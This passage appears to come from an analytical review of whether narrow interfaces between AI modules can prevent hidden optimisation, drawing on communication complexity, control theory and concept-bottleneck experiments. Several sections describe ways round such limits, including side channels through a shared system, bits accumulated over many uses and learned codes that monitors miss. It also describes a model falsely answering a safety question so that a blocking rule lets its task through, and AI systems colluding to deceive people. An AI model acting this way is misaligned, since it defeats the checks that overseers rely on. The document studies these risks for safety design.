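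Bortolotti and colleagues found a related problem in the final stage. They trained a concept bottleneck on pairs of digits but left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. With labels for every concept, the model scored 0.97 on the kinds of pair included in training and 0.40 on the kind left out. When they also trained the final stage on the true digits and their answers, the score on the kind left out rose to 0.97.

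## How few bits coordinated action needs

Noise or a finite codebook can limit how many bits an interface carries, regardless of what its units are named. Such a limit prevents a computation from spanning two modules only if the computation needs more bits than the interface can carry. Researchers in communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, and control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems, have worked out how many bits joint tasks need, and for many tasks the number is surprisingly small.

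### Two parties with half the input each

Yao (1979) posed the basic problem in *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*. One person knows a whole number i, another knows a whole number j, and together they must compute a yes-or-no function of both. They send each other one bit at a time, following a scheme they agreed on in advance. The function's communication complexity is the number of bits needed in the worst case by the scheme that keeps that number lowest. In Yao's example, they must determine whether i + j is odd. One bit is enough, however long the numbers are, because the second person only needs to know whether i is odd.

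Checking whether two parties hold identical n-bit strings takes far more communication if the answer must always be right. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), a set of lecture notes, proves that every such scheme needs at least n bits. If a scheme used fewer, there would be fewer possible conversations than strings, so for some pair of different strings, x and x′, the conversation would be the same when both parties hold x as when both hold x′. If one party held x and the other x′, that same conversation would occur, because each party's messages depend only on its own string and the messages so far. The parties would then wrongly conclude that their strings match.

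The parties need far fewer bits if they can accept a small chance of error and share a random string of n bits. Each party counts the positions where both its own string and the random string have a 1, and the first party sends one bit to indicate whether its count is odd. If the parties' strings are identical, their counts are always both odd or both even. If the strings differ anywhere, this still happens half the time. With two random strings, the chance of missing a difference is 25%, and with twenty it is less than one in a million. Twenty bits are therefore enough whether the parties' strings have a thousand bits or a billion.

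The theory assumes that both parties have unlimited computing power and can agree on any scheme beforehand. A proof that a task needs n bits therefore applies to every neural network, however it was trained. A scheme that uses few bits shows only that the amount of communication need not be an obstacle, and a network might never learn that scheme in training. The equality test, for instance, relies on checking whether counts are odd or even, which networks are slow to learn.

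### Choosing among shared plans

Suppose two modules store the same numbered list of 1,000 plans, and one of them picks a plan based on input that only it receives. To get the other module to follow the same plan, it needs to send only the plan's number, which takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. An interface of ten yes-or-no concepts could carry that number. Even if each plan were a million bits long, the message would be no longer, because it only has to identify the plan. The first module can also score all 1,000 plans internally, so the search for a good plan doesn't have to cross the interface.

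This example assumes that training gave both modules the same numbered list of plans. Otherwise, number 417 could select different plans in the sender and receiver. Joint training could produce matching lists because it adjusts both modules together, as it did for the agents that developed their own symbols. Separately trained modules would be less likely to have matching lists, so the sender might have to transmit the whole plan.

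The standard proof of Newman's theorem in communication complexity also relies on a shared list. The theorem covers parties who have no common source of random bits. Before they receive their inputs, they agree on a list of random strings, with the number of strings proportional to n, the input length in bits. One party then picks a string at random and sends its position in the list, which takes about log₂ n bits. For two inputs of a million bits each, this adds little more than 20 bits to the number needed to compare them.

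*Coordination Capacity* (Cuff, Permuter and Cover, 2009) examines what patterns of joint action a network of devices can produce with limited communication. If the devices share random numbers, perhaps generated from a common clock, they can produce any pattern without communicating. For example, two modules could both follow plan 417 at noon and plan 62 a minute later. Communication becomes necessary when outside events determine what one device does and the other has to respond. If X is the first device's action and Y is the second's, the messages must then carry at least the mutual information I(X;Y) in bits per action, averaged over a long series.

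With 1,000 equally likely plans, always matching the other device's plan takes 9.97 bits by this formula. Avoiding its plan takes far fewer bits. Cuff and colleagues calculate that picking a different task from a list of k takes log₂(k/(k − 1)) bits, which is 1 bit for two tasks but only about 0.0014 bits for 1,000. The number of bits needed therefore depends on how closely one module's action has to follow information that only the other has, regardless of how complicated the actions are.

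### When both modules have private information

Ten bits are enough in the shared-plans example because one module can make the choice alone. The two modules need more communication if they must find a plan that works for both, and each has information only about which of the 1,000 plans would work for itself. If each plan has an even chance of suiting each module, independently, one module can send the number of a plan that suits it, using 10 bits, and the other can return a yes or no, using 1 bit. They repeat this until the answer is yes, which takes two rounds, or 22 bits, on average.

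In harder cases, the modules may have to exchange nearly everything they know. The disjointness problem is to find out whether two sets share a member. With n plans, a scheme that is never wrong needs at least n bits. According to the lecture notes, Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, and later Razborov, proved that the number of bits grows in proportion to n even if the parties share random strings and may be wrong a third of the time. In Razborov's hard cases, each party's set contains exactly a quarter of the items, and the sets share either one item or none. With 1,000 plans, a proposal from one module's 250 would have at most a 1 in 250 chance of suiting the other. A tight limit on the interface therefore blocks this task, whatever the training method.

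These hard cases depend on a particular correlation between the two sets. If the sets are independent, the number of bits needed grows only in proportion to √n. Large independent sets almost always overlap, so the parties can safely guess that they do, and small sets take few bits to list. With a million plans, the difficult size is about 1,000 plans per set, where the chance of no overlap is 37%. Listing 1,000 plans at 20 bits each takes 20,000 bits, a fiftieth of the million bits needed to mark every plan as suitable or not, and more efficient schemes use even fewer.

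*Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the √n result and extends it to correlated sets. If the two sets have at most k bits of mutual information, exchanging a number of bits proportional to √(n(k + 1)/ε) is enough, where ε is the permitted error rate. Modules that observe the same situation will usually have correlated information, so a designer can't rely on the independent case, which needs fewer bits. But the correlation may not be of the kind that makes the problem hard, so to show that a limit blocks a task, the designer would need to know how the two modules' private information is related.

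The direction of communication can matter as much as the amount. Suppose one module stores a record of a million bits, and another needs just one of them. If the second module can send a request, it sends the bit's position, which takes 20 bits, and gets a 1-bit answer. If messages can travel only from the first module to the second, the first has no information about which bit the second needs. It must send a number of bits proportional to the record's length, even if the second module is allowed to be wrong sometimes. Removing the channel for requests can therefore prevent a task that would otherwise take 21 bits of communication.

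### Keeping an unstable system steady

Control theorists ask how many bits per step a controller needs to keep a system from running away. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) studied a system whose distance from its target, X, changes at each step by the rule

Xₙ₊₁ = aXₙ + Zₙ − Uₙ,

where a is the factor by which an uncorrected error grows, Z is a random disturbance and U is the controller's correction. A sensor observes X and sends one of M possible messages per step. The controller has to choose its corrections from these messages alone.

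Suppose errors double at each step (a = 2), disturbances never exceed 1, and the controller knows that X lies within some distance C of zero. One bit, such as the sign of X, halves the range of possible values. Doubling restores the old width, and the disturbance adds 1 on each side, so the range grows at every step. With three possible messages, the sensor can cut the range to a third. Doubling then brings it to only two-thirds of its old width, so even with the disturbance added, the system eventually stays within about 3 of its target.

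Kostina and colleagues prove that the minimum number of messages is a, rounded down to a whole number, plus one. When errors double at each step (a = 2), that is three messages, or log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If the number of messages can vary from step to step, the average number of bits per step can fall to just above log₂ a, which is 1 bit in this case. Such results are known as data-rate theorems. A controller that receives less than 1 bit per step on average cannot stabilise this system, however it is trained.

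When errors grow by a factor of less than two, one bit per step is enough, but the system may stay far from its target. With disturbances of at most 1, it settles within 1/(1 − a/2) of the target, which is 4 for a = 1.5 and 200 for a = 1.99. To handle rare, very large disturbances, the sensor uses some of its bits to report whether X is still in the expected range. If it isn't, the controller searches larger and larger ranges until it finds X.

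*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general form of the theorem for noiseless linear systems with many changing quantities. The minimum capacity is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors (the eigenvalues) in the unstable directions. Directions in which errors shrink without control add nothing. If a machine has a thousand independent quantities, and errors double at each step in three of them and shrink in the rest, controlling it takes just over 3 bits per step. A single probability in the 32-bit format can carry about 30 bits. A limit that prevents this kind of control would therefore have to be far below the capacity of an ordinary real-valued unit.

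### Signalling through the system itself

Limits on an interface apply only to the messages that pass through it. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen described a control problem in which two controllers have no channel between them, yet the first can help the second by choosing where to leave the system. The first controller observes the system's state x₀ exactly and can shift it by u₁. The second observes the shifted state through noise and can subtract any amount from it without penalty. The total penalty is k²u₁² plus the square of whatever remains.

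If a single controller handled this kind of problem (a linear system, normally distributed noise and squared costs), its best correction would be a linear function of what it observed. Witsenhausen's problem is a famous counterexample to the common expectation that the same would hold for two controllers. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, analyse a version with bounded noise that makes it easy to see why it doesn't.

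Suppose the noise is evenly spread between −1 and 1. The first controller shifts the state to the nearest even number. If the state is 7.3, it becomes 8, a shift of 0.7. The second controller might then observe 8.6. It rounds this to the nearest even number, 8, and subtracts 8 from the state, which leaves exactly zero. The shift is never larger than 1, so the total cost is at most k².

With k = 0.1 and an initial state that typically lies about 100 from zero, the cost of rounding is at most 0.01. The best linear strategy has a cost of about 0.33, because the second controller can't remove the error caused by the noise. Cancelling the whole state in advance would avoid that error, but its cost would be about 100. Grover and Sahai show that the advantage of rounding over linear strategies can be arbitrarily large. They describe the first controller as communicating with the second by changing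 the state.

In this example, the second controller's observation carries about 7.7 bits about the shifted state with or without rounding. Rounding restricts the state to values that can be told apart despite the noise, so those bits are enough to identify it exactly. Measuring only the mutual information between the shifted state and the observation would not show whether the state can be identified exactly.

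The control theorist John Doyle questioned whether the problem matters in practice, because engineers can usually connect two controllers directly. If the connection is perfect and extremely fast, linear strategies are optimal again and the controllers don't need to signal through the system. Grover and Sahai reply that no real connection has unlimited capacity. They report that for any finite capacity, strategies that signal through the system can still beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control* (2010) also concludes that a separate channel is no substitute for signalling through the system.

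Both sides' arguments suggest that narrowing an official interface could make it more worthwhile to signal through a shared system, a side channel to which the interface's limit would not apply. These strategies come from mathematical analysis, which does not show whether training would find them.

*The Control Plant as A Communication Channel* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) presents a scheme for two agents to steer a system together when only the leader knows the target. Both agents observe the system's state. The leader encodes the target in a small signal, which it adds to its ordinary corrections. The follower calculates how the system would have moved without this signal or any disturbance, and uses the difference from the actual movement to improve its estimate of the target. Chen and Gündüz prove that the follower's error falls steadily to zero if the leader keeps signalling in every direction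 it can control.

The signal pushes the system slightly off course. Even so, the agents' overall performance in simulations was close to the best possible for agents that can communicate directly. However, the follower has to know the leader's rule in advance to separate the signal from ordinary corrections. Engineers gave the agents that rule, just as both modules were given the same list in the shared-plans example.

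### Small messages over many steps

Even a weak signal can convey a target if the leader repeats it often enough. By Shannon's formula, a signal with a tenth of the power of the random disturbance carries at most ½ log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.07 bits per step. After 100 steps the total is nearly 7 bits, enough in the ideal case to shrink the follower's typical error about a hundredfold. An observer would see fluctuations only about 5% larger than usual.

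Bits also add up over repeated uses of an official interface. A module with a one-bit interface can send the number of one of 1,000 plans in ten uses. In a million uses, it could send a list marking which of a million plans suit it, which would solve even the hardest disjointness problem of that size. A limit on bits per use therefore restricts a long computation only if the number of uses is also limited.

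Accumulating bits over many steps doesn't help when the information goes out of date before it arrives. If the set of plans that suit each module changes completely at every step, a module with 1,000 plans has up to 1,000 new bits to report per step, and a ten-bit interface falls further and further behind. The data-rate theorem similarly compares the rate at which bits arrive with the rate at which the error grows. Tight limits are most effective against tasks like this, where both sides keep acquiring private information and the right action depends on most of it.

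Adding up bits also requires memory, because the receiver has to store what has arrived and the sender has to track what it has sent. In the question-and-answer game with coloured shapes, an answerer without memory could no longer spread a private code over two replies. A designer could likewise clear both modules' memories after every use, but this would make them worse at any legitimate task that takes several steps. Information can also remain in the system the modules act on. If one module changes a digit in a shared file, the other can still read the new digit after both memories are cleared.

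## Modular designs meant to prevent hidden optimisation

Many people who propose modular AI systems expect them to be safer than one large network. Their arguments usually depend more on how each module is trained and what information it receives than on how many bits pass between modules.

### What the original proposals claim

Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many narrow AI services instead of one general system, as a way to make mesa-optimisers less likely. Their argument concerns the variety of situations a network has to handle. Training can build fixed rules of thumb into the network, or it can build a search procedure that works out what to do in each new situation. They compare the two in a toy model, where one bit of optimisation halves the set of possible policies. Suppose training supplies P bits, there are N situations that each need a different policy, and a search procedure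 worth x bits per situation takes f(x) bits to build. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

For example, let P be 1,000 bits, and let a search worth 20 bits take 500 bits to build. With ten situations, fixed rules alone provide 100 bits for each, and adding the search reduces this to 50 + 20 = 70. With a hundred situations, fixed rules provide 10 bits for each, and the search raises this to 5 + 20 = 25. The search becomes worthwhile once N exceeds f(x)/x, which here is 500/20 = 25. Ten services that handle ten situations each would each stay below that threshold, even though together they handle a hundred.

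This argument doesn't depend on how the services communicate, and Hubinger and colleagues don't include the width of the channels between modules among the conditions they discuss. Their "information funnel" refers to the way evolution shapes brains only indirectly, through DNA. They think such a funnel might favour mesa-optimisers, because a search procedure is a compact substitute for a long list of rules. They also expect memory to favour mesa-optimisers, since a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation. Modules that repeatedly exchange messages could gain the same advantage.

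Drexler points out that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages. If a vision module has never received a company's passwords, in training or in use, no encoding will let it send them. This follows from the data processing inequality and holds even for a wide interface made of unreadable vectors, which Drexler accepts. The guarantee covers only information that a module lacks, so it does not limit how modules use the information they need for their work.

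He also argues that competition for computing resources will remove abilities that use a lot of computation and are irrelevant to a system's task. Leakage can persist, because it often takes little computation and improves the score. For monitoring, he suggests training another network to look for a particular kind of information in an opaque representation, provided the representation is not "adversarially opaque". But a code that sender and receiver learned together may be hard to read even if nobody meant to hide it.

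Drexler allows for end-to-end training, but expects developers to use it for components with bounded tasks. He notes that the parts of a system trained end to end do not correspond to separate tasks. Developers who want the protection of modularity therefore have to set objectives for each component, and labelling groups of layers in a jointly trained network as modules is not enough. He also calls for further research on how to stop coupled services from developing agent-like behaviour.

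### Four current designs

The table compares four designs on the points that matter most for leakage. Two are language models with named concepts; one classifies text and the other writes it. The third is a typed decision model that answers fixed questions, and a rule turns its answers into an action. The fourth, AFGW, is a small language model whose modules communicate through a shared workspace.

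| Design | What crosses the interface | Limit in bits | Joint training of sender and receiver | Side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept model that classifies | Hundreds of real-valued concept scores | None | No, but class labels shape the concept targets | None |
| Concept model that writes | A few concept scores and many other values | None | Yes | Unlabelled units |
| Typed decision model | Chosen options, or a probability for each | Only if the rule ignores the probabilities | No, a developer writes the rule | Depends on the surrounding software |
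| AFGW | A real-valued vector | None | Yes | None in the main version |

### Concept bottleneck language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built both concept models in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. To make the classifier, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. An existing model scored how closely each text matched each concept, and the network learned to reproduce these scores. The researchers trained the final layer afterwards, so its errors never changed the concept units. The classifier has no unlabelled units alongside the named ones.

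This sequence removes the reward for leaking, but another step puts information about the class into the concept targets. Before training the concept units, Sun and colleagues set a concept's target score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different class from the concept. A positive review that complains about prices therefore gets a zero for "overpriced". Any target above zero reveals the class, so the units learn to classify the text as well as detect concepts. This step raised accuracy on restaurant and business reviews from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above that of an ordinary network.

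Sun and colleagues present the step as a correction of bad scores. When people rated how well the resulting units' names matched the texts that activated them most, the units scored 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for an earlier kind of model. But that test leaves out texts that a unit wrongly ignores, such as the positive review with a complaint about prices.

In another test, the researchers switched off the "overpriced" unit, which changed the classification of 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model found clear signs of the concept in 79% of them. It may have missed complaints about price in the other 564, or the unit may have helped classify those reviews as negative for reasons unrelated to price.

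Sun and colleagues gave the text-writing model between two and fourteen named concepts, such as "sport" and "business", which are far too few to determine the next word. They therefore added a parallel layer of unlabelled units and trained everything jointly. The training objective also penalises the final layer's weights on the named units but not on the unlabelled ones, which further encourages the model to use this side channel.

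To keep the concepts out of this channel, they trained a linear classifier to detect them in the unlabelled units and trained those units to make the classifier fail. They then tested whether a person could steer the text by setting one named unit to 100 and the others to zero. The table gives the share of generated texts that matched the chosen category.

| Training data | Categories | With the opposing classifier | Without it |
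|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% |
| News (AG News) | 4 | 85% | 52% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 14 | 76% | 21% |

The two versions differed by less than half a percentage point in concept accuracy, so this measure could not show whether the named units controlled the text. The opposing classifier clearly helped, but Sun and colleagues exaggerate a little when they call steering without it close to random, since 52% on news is twice the rate expected by chance.

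Setting a named unit to 100 shows that a large change to it usually controls the output, but not how much the model relies on the named units when nobody intervenes. A linear classifier can also miss information that the final layer can use, just as logistic regression missed whether two values agreed. Suppose two unlabelled units each take the value 1 or −1, and they agree for sport and disagree for business. The final layer scores every word separately, so it can favour "goal" when both units are 1, "referee" when both are −1, and "profit" or "shares" when they differ. Nobody has checked whether the trained model encodes topics this way.

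The researchers also built a chatbot with named units for harmful requests and harmful replies. It recognised harmful requests 99.96% of the time, but steering its replies through the named units succeeded only 91% of the time.

### Typed decision models

Skirzyński and colleagues describe typed decision models as a form of concept bottleneck. A developer writes questions, such as "Does this command delete files?", and a fixed set of answer options for each. A language model picks an option for each question and assigns a probability to each option. The developer also writes a rule that turns the answers into an action, such as letting an AI agent take its next step.

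Five questions with four options each allow 4⁵ = 1,024 sets of answers, or 10 bits. The probabilities can carry much more if the rule uses them, but a rule that only allows or blocks a step still passes on at most 1 bit. The rule also can't learn to read a code, because training doesn't change it.

The language model can still adapt to the rule, even though the rule is fixed and can't adapt to the model. Suppose a developer trains the model further on whether the agent's tasks succeeded. If the rule blocks every command that deletes files, and some tasks require deleting files, the model gets a better score by answering "no" when the true answer is "yes". To remove that incentive, the developer has to train the model on whether its answers are correct, without using the success of the final action.

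The 1-bit limit applies only to the decision. If the rule lets an agent send an email, the text of that email can carry thousands of bits. A second agent that reads the email receives information that never passed through the questions.

With fixed rules, small error rates in detection can also produce much larger error rates in the final output. Skirzyński and colleagues tested concept models on Sudoku boards, which are valid only if 27 rows, columns and blocks each contain every digit once. If a detector independently gets each check wrong 1% of the time, a rule that requires all 27 checks to pass rejects 24% of valid boards, and at a 3% error rate it rejects 56%. Joint training could let the later part compensate for such errors, but it also lets the parts develop a code for passing hidden information.

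Still, separating the checks from the decision can improve performance. A standard concept bottleneck could decide 80% of the Sudoku boards while staying 99% accurate on those it decided, whereas an ordinary network could decide only 3%. The advantage shrank on blurry images, where the bottleneck could decide 59%. These models learned their final stage from data, so the result supports dividing up the task more than it supports handwritten rules. Sudoku also suits this approach unusually well, because the 27 concepts fully determine the answer.

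A language model's average accuracy on the questions can also be misleading. In the robot experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues compared a language model with a simulated expert. Both were right about 80% of the time when correcting concepts, but the expert's corrections brought 42% of the benefit of perfect ones, while the language model's brought only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correction. A typed decision model could have the same weakness if its errors fall on the question that decides the action.

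### What a global workspace computes

Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to specialised processes that use it. Some researchers build neural networks this way, with separate modules that exchange information through a shared workspace. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, point out that the presence of a workspace in a network doesn't show which module does the computing. Their tests matter for safety because they can show whether a computation is spread across modules.

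In AFGW, one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is, so neither can answer "Where is the football?" alone. The first could send the holder's name for the second to look up in its own memory, which He and Wu call recombination. In versions where the first module can read both memories, it could instead work out the location itself and send it for the second to repeat, which they call relay. Cutting the channel between the modules would ruin the answer in both cases.

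One test checks whether the second module ignores the first module's message, repeats a finished answer from it, or uses it to look up a person in its own memory. The test replaces the message with one from a different story, then checks where the second module says the football is. In the original story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. After the swap, the second module should answer "room" if it ignores the message, "kitchen" if it repeats a finished answer, and "hospital" if it looks up Bill in its own memory. On small networks built to work in a known way, the test gave the correct result in all 4,096 cases.

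The full protocol has four steps, which He and Wu applied to four trained AFGW models.

- Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy on two-step questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that need only one memory.
- Swapping the message produced the combined answer, "hospital" in the example, in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap.
- Restoring the second module's original memory query while leaving the swapped message in place brought back the original output in all but one case. Changing only the query reproduced the effect of the swap, again in all but one case. The message therefore works by changing which record the module looks up.
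- In a separate version with three receiving modules, one swapped message made all three give their own combined answers in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the swap.

The only labels in training were the answers, so the modules had to learn what to send. What they learned to compute depended on the training data. In one pair of models with the same design, the first module could read both memories. For one model, He and Wu scrambled the second module's records during training, so that only the first module could find the answer. Both models answered at least 511 of 512 test questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. After a swap, the model trained on scrambled records repeated the other story's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other model combined the message with its own memory in all 512.

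A limit on the number of bits would not distinguish these two models. AFGW's stories have four people and four places, so a person's name and a finished answer each take 2 bits. He and Wu did not impose such a limit and leave tests of limited capacity to later work.

They also show why switching off a channel is a poor test of whether modules use it. When they added a second route between the memories, two models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers after the workspace was zeroed, but swapping its messages changed 76 and 134 outputs to the combined answer. An auditor who only switched off the workspace might have missed its effect on many answers. A channel can also be largely unnecessary. In another design, one module could read every record, and the models answered 2,017 of 2,048 questions correctly without the broadcast.

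### Separate training as a safeguard

One argument for modular designs is that most of the codes described so far came from training sender and receiver together. Much of the incentive to leak disappears if the sender is not rewarded for helping the receiver, the receiver never learns to decode hidden details, and people choose the format of the messages. The evidence from concept models largely supports this. Independently trained models that passed only yes-or-no values had leakage scores near zero. However, these restrictions reduce accuracy when the concepts are incomplete or hard to detect, as with the bird photographs, where joint training was clearly more accurate.

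Separate training does not remove information that gets into a message by accident, as happened with the soft scores for absent digits. It also protects less when the modules share an origin, because two modules built from the same language model may have much in common before their separate training. Two copies of GPT-4o could partly decode each other's invented codes without a shared code set in advance, and fine-tuning on number lists passed on a preference mainly between closely related models.

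Developers can also reintroduce some joint optimisation pressure without noticing. If they build 1,000 combinations of separately trained modules and keep the one that performs best, they apply about 10 bits of selection to the whole system. That is very little compared with ordinary training, which adjusts every parameter many times, but it could favour a combination whose modules happen to share a useful code. Fine-tuning the assembled system would restore the full pressure.

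Drexler considers a harder case, in which advanced question-answering systems might deliberately deceive people and cover for one another. He argues that developers can disrupt such collusion by using many systems with different histories and opposing objectives, and by letting any one of them expose a bad answer. He also proposes giving each system only the information its task requires and running it without memory of earlier tasks. Different histories make a shared code less likely, and the lack of memory stops systems from developing one during use. But joint training can produce a code before the systems are used, and copies of one model share the same history. Drexler bases his argument on reasoning about incentives, not on experiments.

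### Search across modules

None of the experiments described here has shown a trained network pursuing its own objective through a search that spans modules connected by a narrow channel. AFGW comes closest, because its modules learned to divide a computation that neither could complete alone. But that computation, looking up a person and then that person's location, is not a search, because no module proposes several plans or scores them against an objective. The hidden photographs in CycleGAN's maps and the private codes of cooperating agents also show that information crosses an interface, but not that the networks on either side plan anything.

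The calculations about communication show that a narrow channel need not prevent such a search, since 10 bits can select one of 1,000 shared plans, but they do not show that training would produce such a search. He and Wu's swap could help test whether it does. One module could store the possible routes through a maze and another the cost of each road, with a fixed limit on the bits passed between them. The first module would then receive a cost message from a different maze and would have to choose the route in its own maze with the lowest total cost under the new costs.

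Success would show that the modules combine their information to make a choice, but they might do so with memorised rules. To show that the network is searching, researchers would also have to find the candidate routes and their scores inside the modules, and show that changing a score changes which route the network chooses. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that optimisers are hard to identify because the term has no precise general definition.
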